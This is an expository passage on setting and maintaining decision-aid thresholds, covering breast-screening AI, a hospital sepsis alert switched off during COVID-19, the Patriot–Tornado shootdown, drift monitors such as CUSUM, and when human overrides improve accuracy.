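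The next table shows the average settings of the two groups that received extra information. The values are natural logarithms of β, so zero is the midpoint and higher numbers mean fewer red signals. Participants lost 120 points for the costly kind of error and 50 for the other kind.

| Faulty items | Costly error | Best setting | Predictive values shown | Diagnostic values shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
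| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

No group's settings were optimal. When the share of faulty items changed, the optimal setting moved by about 3.5. Participants who saw predictive values moved theirs by about that much, while those who saw diagnostic values moved theirs by only a third as much. When the costs changed, the optimal setting moved by about 1.75, but participants who saw predictive values moved theirs by only 0.2.

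Participants lost an average of 8.7 points per item with predictive values, 9.9 with diagnostic values and 11.8 with neither. Only the difference between having predictive values and having neither was statistically significant. The groups spent similar amounts of time choosing, so the better results did not come from greater effort.

A second experiment, with 57 students, separated the effect of the fault rate from the effect of the costs of errors. Starting from the same case, the researchers changed either the fault rate or the costs, and each change lowered the best setting from 1.7 to −0.9. When the fault rate changed, participants given predictive values chose −1.6, which was lower than necessary. When the costs changed, they chose 0.4, while participants given diagnostic values came closer to the best setting with −0.4. Predictive values can therefore lead to worse settings than diagnostic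 values when the costs of errors change.

Participants' own descriptions suggest why. Many looked for a threshold at which one of the displayed percentages was about 95 and the other about 85. This rule happened to work when the fault rate determined the best setting, but it stopped people from accepting a threshold at which many of the signals would be wrong. Botzer and colleagues expected the rule to fail badly for very rare faults, which they did not test. In the sepsis example, for 80 percent of alerts to be right, the threshold would have to be so high that the aid caught only 10 percent of events.

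The students also overrode some signals, following between 90 and 97 percent of them on average. This was a mistake, because they had no other evidence about the items and would have scored best by following every signal. They were more likely to ignore a red signal when faults were rare. Still, a user who plans to ignore some alerts might sensibly want fewer of them.

Real users will often find the task harder than the participants did, because the participants knew the fault rate and the exact penalty for each error, and they learned after every item whether they had been right. Real events also often occur in far fewer than 15 percent of cases.

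An earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) was more encouraging. Botzer and colleagues report that participants who adjusted the threshold themselves performed almost as well as those whose system set the optimal threshold automatically, even though about 30 percent of their adjustments went in the wrong direction.

These two findings are compatible if most of the errors in setting the threshold were small, because small departures from the best setting do little extra harm. If a miss is as harmful as 49 false alarms in the sepsis example, the best threshold is 1. Setting it a quarter of a standard deviation too high raises the total harm from misses and false alarms by 5 percent, half a standard deviation by 18 percent, and a full standard deviation by 65 percent. Occasional small adjustments in the wrong direction may therefore do little harm, but a user who repeatedly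 raises the threshold in response to false alarms could do a great deal.

Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating the threshold from a formula and setting it automatically wherever possible, but someone still has to decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A designer could ask users how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more event, then show them how many alerts and misses the resulting threshold would have produced in past cases. The experiments did not test this approach, but it would let users state what they value without having to judge which percentages look acceptable.

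### The best setting also depends on who receives the alerts

The formula treats the alert as the final decision. Usually, a person checks the alert and may also notice an event that raised no alert, which can move the best threshold up or down. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (2000), Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues model the driver and the warning device as two decision makers working as a team. In their model, the device's best threshold generally differs from the one that would be best if it decided alone.

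One reason to set the threshold higher is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who receive many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. If the ward's staff acted on every alert at the higher threshold but only half of the alerts at the midpoint, they would treat 50 percent of the patients with sepsis at the higher threshold and 42 percent at the midpoint, even though the midpoint would flag more of these patients.

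However, more false alarms do not always make the combined result worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alerting system made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 encounters. In another, with a lower threshold, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the alerts at the lower threshold, but they identified conflicts more accurately and steered better. Because the system missed fewer conflicts, they could probably pay less attention to the traffic display while it was silent.

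This result may not apply to rare events. More than half of the encounters were real conflicts, so 72 percent of the alerts were correct even at the lower threshold. Pilots might respond differently if 90 percent of alerts were false.

Users also differ in skill, but Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, point out that plausible arguments about skill can support opposite settings. Novice drivers miss signs of danger, so they might need a more sensitive collision alarm than experts do. But novices might also brake dangerously at false alarms that experts would ignore, and so need a less sensitive one. Designers can find out which effect is larger only by testing.

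Gadala and colleagues ran such a test with a simulated spell-checker. Forty-seven people each edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, and another of each with a stricter setting. In an easy passage, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 misspellings and nine correct words. The stricter setting highlighted seven of the misspellings and three correct words, so each setting made nine errors.

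On average, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the stricter one, and about 12 in difficult passages with either. But the effect of the setting varied with the editor's skill. On easy passages, the better editors made 30 percent fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

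The evidence that skill and difficulty together affect the best setting is fairly good, since three of four tests were statistically significant and the fourth was very close to significant. Only one of eight tests found a significant effect of skill alone, so the evidence for that is weak. The 30 percent figure is the largest effect among several comparisons, so repeating the experiment might well produce a smaller one.

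Participants did not reliably prefer the setting that had helped them. Of the 35 who expressed a preference, the number who chose their better setting could be explained by chance. Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the setting made a larger difference. This suggests that a user's preference for a setting is poor evidence that it works. However, participants gave their preferences after the task and without seeing their scores, so the experiment does not show what people would choose with good feedback.

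### Who sets the threshold for breast-screening AI

Some of the best recent evidence on thresholds in practice comes from breast screening. The software scores each set of X-ray images, and the threshold determines which sets it flags as suspicious. In many countries two people read each set, and a panel or a further reader settles disagreements. An additional flag therefore usually adds some reading time, and sometimes leads to a healthy woman being recalled for unnecessary tests.

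Suppliers give hospitals different amounts of choice. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) describes a program that lets the user set in advance the score at which it marks a suspicious area. The default is 60 out of 100. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a Scottish study of 10,889 women, de Vries, Lip and colleagues compared four thresholds that the supplier had fixed in advance, from the strictest (1) to the most sensitive (4), in 17 ways of using the software.

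In one of these, the software flagged scans that the human readers had cleared, and people looked at them again. At threshold 2, they reviewed 1,345 additional scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. At the stricter threshold 1, they would have recalled about ten fewer women and found one fewer cancer. A difference of one cancer is too small to show how many more cancers the stricter setting would miss in the long run.

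The study also shows why one program may need more than one threshold. In its main design, the software used threshold 3 to replace the second reader when both it and the first reader judged a scan clear. It used the less sensitive threshold 2 to send scans back for another look. This combination would have found 10.4 percent more cancers than ordinary double reading, with about the same number of recalls and up to 31 percent less reading. Other combinations saved slightly more work and reduced recalls, but missed some of the additional cancers.

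There are several rules for choosing a threshold, and each implies how much weight to give a missed cancer. One rule is to match the software to human readers. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), the supplier recommended flagging scores of 10 and above, which caught cancer in 282 of 318 affected breasts. A threshold of 4.5 caught 293 and matched the human readers' rate of correctly clearing breasts without cancer. The recommended threshold therefore missed cancer in 11 more breasts than the matched one, but raised fewer false alarms than the human readers.

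Another rule is to flag as many cases as staff can handle. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) describes a program to speed up care at an American hospital serving disadvantaged patients. Researchers used 114,229 earlier scans to find the score that would flag the top 10 percent. Under this rule, workload limits the threshold, and the harm of a missed cancer affects it only if someone considers that harm when deciding how much work is feasible.

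A third rule picks the threshold that maximizes the sum of the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women correctly cleared. Although it weights the two shares equally, it treats a miss as being as bad as (1 − P)/P false alarms, because it sets β to 1 in the formula. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* for a Swiss program with 130 cancers among 22,673 scans, so it treated a missed cancer as being as bad as about 173 false alarms.

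For comparison, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026) estimates how the number of cancers found would change if Dutch radiologists recalled more or fewer women for further tests. If they recalled one percentage point more, they might find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 34 additional women recalled. If they recalled one point fewer, they would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 15 women spared a recall. These figures do not establish how many extra recalls are acceptable for each cancer found, and a software flag that a panel then reviews has less serious consequences than a recall. But doctors and the public can debate a trade-off between recalls and missed cancers, which they cannot do with only a score of 23 or 60.

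### Why a threshold that worked can stop working

A threshold can become wrong when the equipment that supplies the aid's data changes. According to *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), a software upgrade on X-ray equipment tripled the share of women that a commercial AI program would have recalled. Recalibrating the threshold brought the share down from about 48 to 13 percent. When de Vries and colleagues began their later study, the supplier advised another recalibration, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals. They used thresholds from older data and paused changes to the X-ray machines.

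In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used scans from around 2016 to set a separate threshold for a Google program at each of two London screening services. They then ran the program on new patients in 2023 and 2024, without letting it influence the women's care. After about two weeks, the program was flagging far more women than the first human reader did at both services, so the researchers raised the thresholds.

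| Service | Program before the change | First reader before | Program after the change | First reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the program to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. After the change, the program just met this target at service 1, but at service 2 it was still more than five points above the reader. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the problem. In the older scans, the program had flagged 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3 percent of those scanned on the model it replaced. The readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed.

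Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold by the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. The whole trial, across 12 screening sites, included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to measure precisely how many the higher thresholds would miss. Like the nurse on the ward, they could see the number of flags within days, but the number of misses would take years to establish. A target based on flags is a reasonable temporary measure, but it can push the threshold too high if the disease has become more common.

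Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) simulated how much harm an unsuitable threshold could do, using Swedish data and three AI programs, in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. They set thresholds on scans from one manufacturer's machines and applied them to scans from another's. Thresholds set on GE scans raised the number of cancers found on Philips scans by 11 to 33 percent, but also raised false alarms by 63 to 442 percent. With thresholds set on Philips scans, the programs found 13 to 33 percent fewer cancers on GE scans. Applying thresholds set only on women in their forties to women of all ages at least doubled the false alarms.

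Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine can correct part of this. In the Swiss data, with a single threshold of 23, the program flagged 23.5 percent of scans from Siemens machines and 5 percent of those from Philips machines. When Blum and colleagues used separate thresholds, the program flagged 12.7 percent of all scans instead of 18.6 percent and caught 111 of the 130 cancers instead of 109. They chose and tested these thresholds on the same scans, so the improvement on new patients would probably be somewhat smaller.

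On the Philips scans, the program still caught only 77 percent of cancers with its own threshold, compared with 94 percent for the radiologists. Its scores separated cancers from healthy tissue less well on those images, and no threshold can make up for a low d′. Blum and colleagues suggest retraining the program for that machine or not using it there.

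## How can users tell when a factor should count for more or less?

Users can tell that a factor should count for more or less if they know something about a case that the aid leaves out, or if they notice that the aid's cases have changed. A change in the cases is usually harder to notice than one odd fact. At the start of the pandemic, nurses reported within weeks that a sepsis alert was going off too often. But in a 2026 test, software that monitored aids for such changes missed eight of 48 and detected the others after about 3,000 patients on average.

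### Three ways a fixed weight goes wrong

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learned that the professor had just broken his leg, nobody would still believe the prediction. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare fact that outweighs everything else.

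Designers can't easily build such facts into a formula. If one record in 10,000 involves a broken leg, a designer with 1,000 records has only about a 10 percent chance of having one to learn from. The broken leg would also need a very large weight. Many aids add up their factors in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), where a probability of 90 percent is 2.2 and 1 percent is −4.6. Lowering the professor's probability from 90 percent to 1 percent would therefore take a weight of −6.8, about three times the size of his whole score. A user who knows about the leg can override the formula, though people may also mistake ordinary facts for decisive ones.

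A factor's importance can also depend on another variable. Suppose 80 percent of patients with sepsis have a fever, compared with 20 percent of other patients. A normal temperature then cuts the odds of sepsis to a quarter. Among patients taking a drug that suppresses fever, suppose the figures are 30 and 10 percent. For them, a normal temperature cuts the odds by only about a fifth. An aid with one fixed weight for fever will be too reassuring about the patients on the drug, too alarming about the others, or both. A designer can correct this with an extra term:

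w₁ × fever + w₂ × drug + w₁₂ × fever × drug

The weight of fever is now w₁ for patients who don't take the drug and w₁ + w₁₂ for those who do. But an aid with 91 factors has 4,095 possible pairs, so a designer who uses a weighted sum has to leave most of them out. Neural networks can learn such combinations by themselves if they are common enough in the training data.

Sometimes the other variable is something the hospital does. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn doctors about using aids on data unlike the data used to develop them. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Older versions were positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in a variety of conditions.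 A positive result should therefore count for less as evidence of a heart attack once the laboratory switches to a newer version.

The supplement also cites a study in which the timing of a laboratory test order influenced a predictive model more than the result did, for up to 86 percent of tests. Doctors order some tests because they are worried, so a model can learn to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital starts ordering such a test routinely, risk scores may rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

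Finally, weights and probabilities that suit one population can be wrong for another. Suppose a clinic's aid for detecting a disease was trained on patients referred by specialists, and the clinic then starts accepting anyone. The disease becomes rarer among its patients, so the aid overestimates everyone's risk even if it weights each symptom correctly.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

If only the base rate has changed, users can correct the aid's probabilities without retraining it:

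new odds = the aid's odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds. Suppose 10 percent of the patients the aid learned from had the disease, but only 2 percent of patients at the clinic now have it. The aid gives a new patient a 30 percent chance of having the disease.

- The aid's odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429.
- The old prior odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111.
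- The new prior odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204.
- The new odds are 0.429 × 0.0204 ÷ 0.111, or 0.079, which is a probability of about 7 percent.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it never changes how patients rank. A user who sees only the uncorrected probabilities can get the same result by moving the threshold. In this example, a doctor who used to act at 30 percent should now act only when the aid shows 70 percent or higher.

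In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker state that the formula assumes only the proportions of patients with and without the disease have changed. Within each group, new patients must look the same to the aid as earlier patients did.

Users often don't know the new base rate, because they don't yet know who has the disease. Under the same assumption, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the aid's own outputs. Their procedure starts with the old base rate and corrects every new patient's probability. It then averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of the base rate, corrects the original probabilities again with this estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

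They tried this on artificial data, which fit the assumption more closely than real data usually do. The neural network had learned from equal numbers of two kinds of case. When the true share of one kind fell to 10 percent, the procedure estimated 14.7 percent on average. The network classified 90.1 percent of the new cases correctly without correction, 93.6 percent with the estimated base rate and 94.0 percent with the true one. A statistical test of whether the base rate had changed was right in every run, including the ten runs in which it had not changed.

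A change in record-keeping can look like a change in the base rate. According to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues, new sepsis codes and payment categories in the United States doubled recorded non-severe sepsis and increased recorded severe sepsis 2.8-fold, almost overnight. The recorded death rate among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had begun diagnosing sepsis in milder cases. A user who entered the new recorded rate into the formula would have raised every patient's odds of sepsis, even though the patients had probably changed very little.

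People are unlikely to make this correction in their heads. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an aid's advice. One version of the aid was trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were less able to follow this version when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, although they could improve with practice when the aid was balanced. They also tended to neglect how rare dengue is, and this neglect and the aid's bias reinforced each other. It is therefore safer to correct the probabilities in the software, before anyone sees them.

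### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a sepsis alert supplied by Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, say the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and caused false alerts. Fever had become a common sign of COVID-19, so it was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than before.

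The formula for a changed base rate would not have solved this problem, because patients without bacterial sepsis no longer looked like earlier ones. Many now had a fever. The procedure for estimating the base rate would probably have made things worse by treating the extra high scores as an increase in sepsis and raising everyone's probability further.

Nurses complained about too many alerts, and the hospital acted three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the complaints against the number of alerts the same model generated at Michigan and elsewhere.

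| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Part of the increase in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. Even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share of patients with an alert would have risen to 14 percent by week 3. The smaller number of patients does not explain the 410 additional alerts a day. Some of these may well have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker on average, but Wong and colleagues did not measure how many were.

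The figures therefore confirm that the nurses were seeing more alerts, but not that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Switching the alert off also deprived patients with bacterial sepsis of a possible warning.

The table also shows that it matters which number people watch. In week 1, there were slightly fewer alerts than before, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise.

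### A missile battery with worldwide settings

An aid's settings can also be wrong from the start if its designers had different circumstances in mind. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

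The computer based this classification on the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics, including its failure to answer a coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

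The board named the criteria as one of eight contributory factors. Another was that the Tornado's identification system had a fault the crew did not know about. A reply to the battery's encrypted signal would have prevented the launch. The battery could not check for a reply to a second, unencrypted signal, which all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded.

How much a missing reply should count depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If enemy missiles never reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100 when 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, but by only 10 when 10 percent fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found that the encrypted identification system had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A missing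 reply was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than a designer would assume if they expected the system to work well.

The base rate of missiles was also much lower than in the heavy missile attack for which the Patriot's largely automatic protocol would be needed. In 30 days of war there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Suppose that a certain radar track is 1,000 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft. If there are equal numbers of each, 99.9 percent of such tracks are missiles. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, 80 percent of them are friendly aircraft. The ratio in Iraq is only a rough guide to the Tornado's case, because the computer classified the Tornado as a different type of missile from those nine.

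The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in recognizing false alarms. The board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This would help most if operators had information that the computer lacked, but this crew had very little of it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. A minute is also too short to work out that the criteria don't suit the country, so someone had to do this before the battery went into service there.

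### Watch conditions that users set

In 1996, Stephanie Guerlain and Peter Bullemer proposed "user-initiated notification", which lets industrial plant operators choose which conditions they want to hear about. The designers of the pilots' route planner had raised a similar idea. *Method and Apparatus for User-Initiated Alarms in Process Control System* (Guerlain, 2002), a patent that Honeywell filed in December 1996, describes how user-initiated notification would work.

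Such a plant may have several hundred measurements, and engineers set alarm limits on many of them to warn of unsafe conditions. But an operator may be waiting for a measurement to reach a value well inside those limits before taking the next step. Some operators left the doors of chart recorders open to remind themselves to keep checking. In extreme cases, they got around the security controls and changed the safety limits. They could then forget to change them back, or fail to tell the next shift.

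Guerlain's design gives operators separate alarms, so they can leave the safety limits alone. Operators choose a sensor or device, the value that should trigger the alarm, how often the computer should check it (every 1 to 60 minutes) and how long the alarm should stay in force. They also choose between a message, a graph and a beep. They can combine conditions with AND and OR, for example to trigger an alarm when a tank is half full and its contents have reached 90°C. The alarms appear in a list, where the next shift can see what their colleagues were worried about.

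Alarms with fixed limits and priorities are often least useful when something goes wrong. *The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (1999) describes settings that suit normal operation but produce an unmanageable number of alarms after even a minor disturbance. Here too, a factor's importance depends on context, since a low flow that would be worrying in normal operation may be expected during startup.

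Users of other decision aids could set watch conditions on the assumptions behind the aids' weights. For example, a hospital could ask for a warning if more than 15 percent of its patients have a fever, and then check whether the sepsis aid still gives fever the right weight.

This method finds only what a user already suspects and a sensor can measure. It can also miss problems because of how a condition is set. For example, the alarm for the half-full tank stays off if the contents reach 90°C when the tank is only a third full, and a check every 60 minutes can miss a brief peak.

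### Lists of conditions to look out for

A written list can include conditions that no sensor measures. Finlayson and colleagues offer one for hospitals, with questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behavior. Examples include whether the hospital has bought new scanners or adopted new diagnostic codes, and whether doctors are using a new treatment. For each question, the list includes what a governance committee should monitor and what doctors and nurses should report. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest running a model silently in a new setting, so that staff can check its predictions before anyone relies on them.

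People can use a list of conditions only if they can tell when one applies. Procedures existed for aircraft whose identification system had failed, but the Tornado's crew did not follow them because they didn't know their system had failed.

A list of conditions under which a program might fail can include only those its writers think of. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a program for detecting hip fractures that received only X-ray images but relied heavily on the scanner's model and brand and the date the X-ray was ordered. Researchers discovered this when the program performed significantly worse on patients matched for these variables. Another program, for detecting melanoma, correctly cleared up to 40 percent fewer harmless spots when a doctor had marked the skin with a surgical pen. A doctor asked to list such conditions would probably not have thought of the order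 date or the pen.

Finlayson and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive. One of its questions is about new diseases and other unexpected events, and their example is Google Flu Trends, which completely missed the swine flu pandemic. This question is a reminder that surprises happen, but it doesn't help people know what to look for. More generally, they advise clinicians to notice when an aid's predictions differ from their own clinical judgment, and they recommend making it easy for staff to report this. The nurses in Michigan, for example, could complain about the alerts without knowing why they had increased.

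Someone also has to be responsible for acting on reports. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, found that people who work with these systems commonly run into drift, a gradual or sudden mismatch between a model and its data. One described a model that performed very well for one group of patients but did not work for others.

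### What automatic monitors find

Software can monitor an aid's inputs, its outputs or its accuracy. Accuracy matters most, but measuring it requires true outcomes, which can take years to arrive, as in breast screening. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but monitoring them can flag harmless changes and miss real drops in accuracy. For example, if a new treatment halves the death rate from a disease, patients may have the same test results and receive the same risk scores as before, so monitoring inputs and outputs would not detect that the scores are now too high.

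*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an input that changed without doing much harm. Clalit Health Services used a model to predict which chronically ill patients were likely to need hospital care, so that nurses could contact them first. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test. Researchers then reran the model at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the shift. They concluded that a similar shift in a more important factor could have affected the final score. The alarm correctly identified a change in the values, but a user would have gained little by retraining the model in response.

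An output monitor can filter out harmless changes of this kind. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated such a monitor with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, so it did not require data on who had died.

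The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. Both changes coincided with worse predictions for some groups of patients. For people with respiratory diseases, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived fell by 12 percentage points. However, the monitor found no shift when two hospitals adopted the more sensitive troponin test, the change that Finlayson and colleagues use as a warning. This may be because the model made little use of troponin.

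The monitor also detected no shift when it compared all the pandemic patients with earlier ones. When Subasri and colleagues used 14-day windows, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. A change that lasts a few weeks can disappear in an average over several months. Shorter windows detect it sooner, but they contain fewer patients, so chance differences between windows are larger.

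Many monitors deal with this by adding up small pieces of evidence in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a program normally reports a certain finding on 10 percent of chest X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a report have doubled, which would make it 18 percent. For each X-ray, the monitor adds

log(probability of this output after the change ÷ probability of it before the change)

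Each X-ray with a reported finding adds 0.60 to a running total, and each X-ray without one subtracts 0.10. In the usual version, the total can't fall below zero. As long as nothing has changed, the total keeps drifting back toward zero, but if the odds of a reported finding have doubled, it tends to rise until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but longer delays in detecting a real change.

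Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used this method on two commercial X-ray programs in a simulated deployment at two British hospital trusts. They adjusted the expected rates for patients' age and sex, and set each chart's limit so that its probability of a false alarm was about 5 percent. A hospital that monitors ten findings for both increases and decreases has 20 charts, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent.

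Most outputs remained stable, and the monitor signaled only a few changes. Nobody knew whether those changes were real, so the study does not show how many alarms were false or how many changes the monitor missed. A separate check for unusual images flagged a small proportion, most of which had quality problems that staff could correct. These results come from one of the two trusts, because the system had deleted the other's data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. Anyone investigating a slow change will need to keep records for longer.

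Luis and colleagues also monitored four readers at each trust as they accepted or rejected the programs' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers took as a possible sign of growing over-reliance. Agreement could also have risen because the readers learned when the programs were right, and these explanations can't be distinguished without the true diagnoses.

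Researchers can count missed changes and false alarms only if they introduce the changes themselves. *KAISEN* (2026) reports such a test of a CUSUM monitor for clinical risk models, with 16 runs in each of three cohorts. With the alarm limit at six standard deviations, the monitor detected 40 of the 48 changes. The average delay was two and a half windows of 1,200 patients, or 3,000 patients. A hospital that scores 100 patients a day would reach that number in a month, but a ward that scores 100 a week would need about seven months.

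| Cohort | Changes detected (out of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 |

The cohorts differed greatly, which the overall figures don't show. All 27 false alarms came from five of the third cohort's 16 runs, and seven of the eight missed changes came from the second cohort. A hospital whose monitor has never raised a false alarm could be like the first cohort or the second, and it can't tell which from the absence of alarms. It could find out by adding artificial changes to a copy of its own data and counting how many the monitor detects.

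The average delay also looks shorter than it should because it leaves out changes the monitor never detected. Raising the limit to eight standard deviations removed the false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns that a high limit can leave a degraded model scoring patients for longer.

Aids that write text are harder to monitor this way because they don't produce a single score. Some hospitals may use a second AI system to judge the first one's output, but the judge can change too, for example when its developer updates the underlying model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases from time to time, because different scores on the same cases reveal a change in the judge. The fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable for current patients, so clinicians also need to review fresh cases, including some that the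 judge rejected. If an aid's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, clinicians would have to review about 185 fresh answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, which would take more than four months at ten answers a week.

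## Do people make an aid more accurate when they adjust or override it?

People sometimes make an aid more accurate by adjusting or overriding it, but in most of the large field studies their changes made little difference on average or reduced accuracy. Planners at three of four companies improved their sales forecasts on average. Most bail judges and many officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse. The people who improved accuracy usually had relevant information that the aid lacked, and the gains were largest where they used it selectively.

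### When an override pays

Overriding an aid improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the aid in the cases they override. Comparing their accuracy across all cases doesn't show whether this is true.

Suppose an aid is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a person working alone would be right in 700. At first she overrides the aid only when she is sure it is wrong, but later she also overrides it when she is less sure.

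| Policy | Overrides | Person right | Aid would have been right | Neither right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when sure | 50 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 87.5% |
| Also when unsure | 150 | 55 | 80 | 15 | 82.5% |

Her first 50 overrides correct 35 errors and spoil 10 right answers, so she improves on the aid even though it is much more accurate than she is. The next 100 correct 20 errors and spoil 70 right answers, which leaves the final answers less accurate than the aid's own.

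The change in accuracy is

(cases the person gets right − cases the aid would have got right) ÷ all cases

where the first two counts cover only the overridden cases. If there are just two possible answers, one of them must be right, so the aid has to be wrong in more than half of the overridden cases for the overrides to pay. When some errors do more harm than others, the same test works with the total harm in place of the counts.

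The condition is slightly different for forecasts, because an adjustment can be partly right. If *e* is actual sales minus the aid's forecast, an adjustment *a* reduces the error only if it has the same sign as *e* and is less than twice as large. Suppose the aid forecasts 100 units and the shop sells 120. Raising the forecast to 110 cuts the error from 20 units to 10, and raising it to 139 cuts the error to 19, but raising it to 150 increases the error to 30.

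### Adjusted sales forecasts

Most companies that forecast demand with software let planners change the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

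An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives a detailed breakdown, though the published figures may differ slightly. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and adjusted between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted about 10 percent. In the table, errors are percentages of actual sales, and an adjustment is "small" if it was below the median for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

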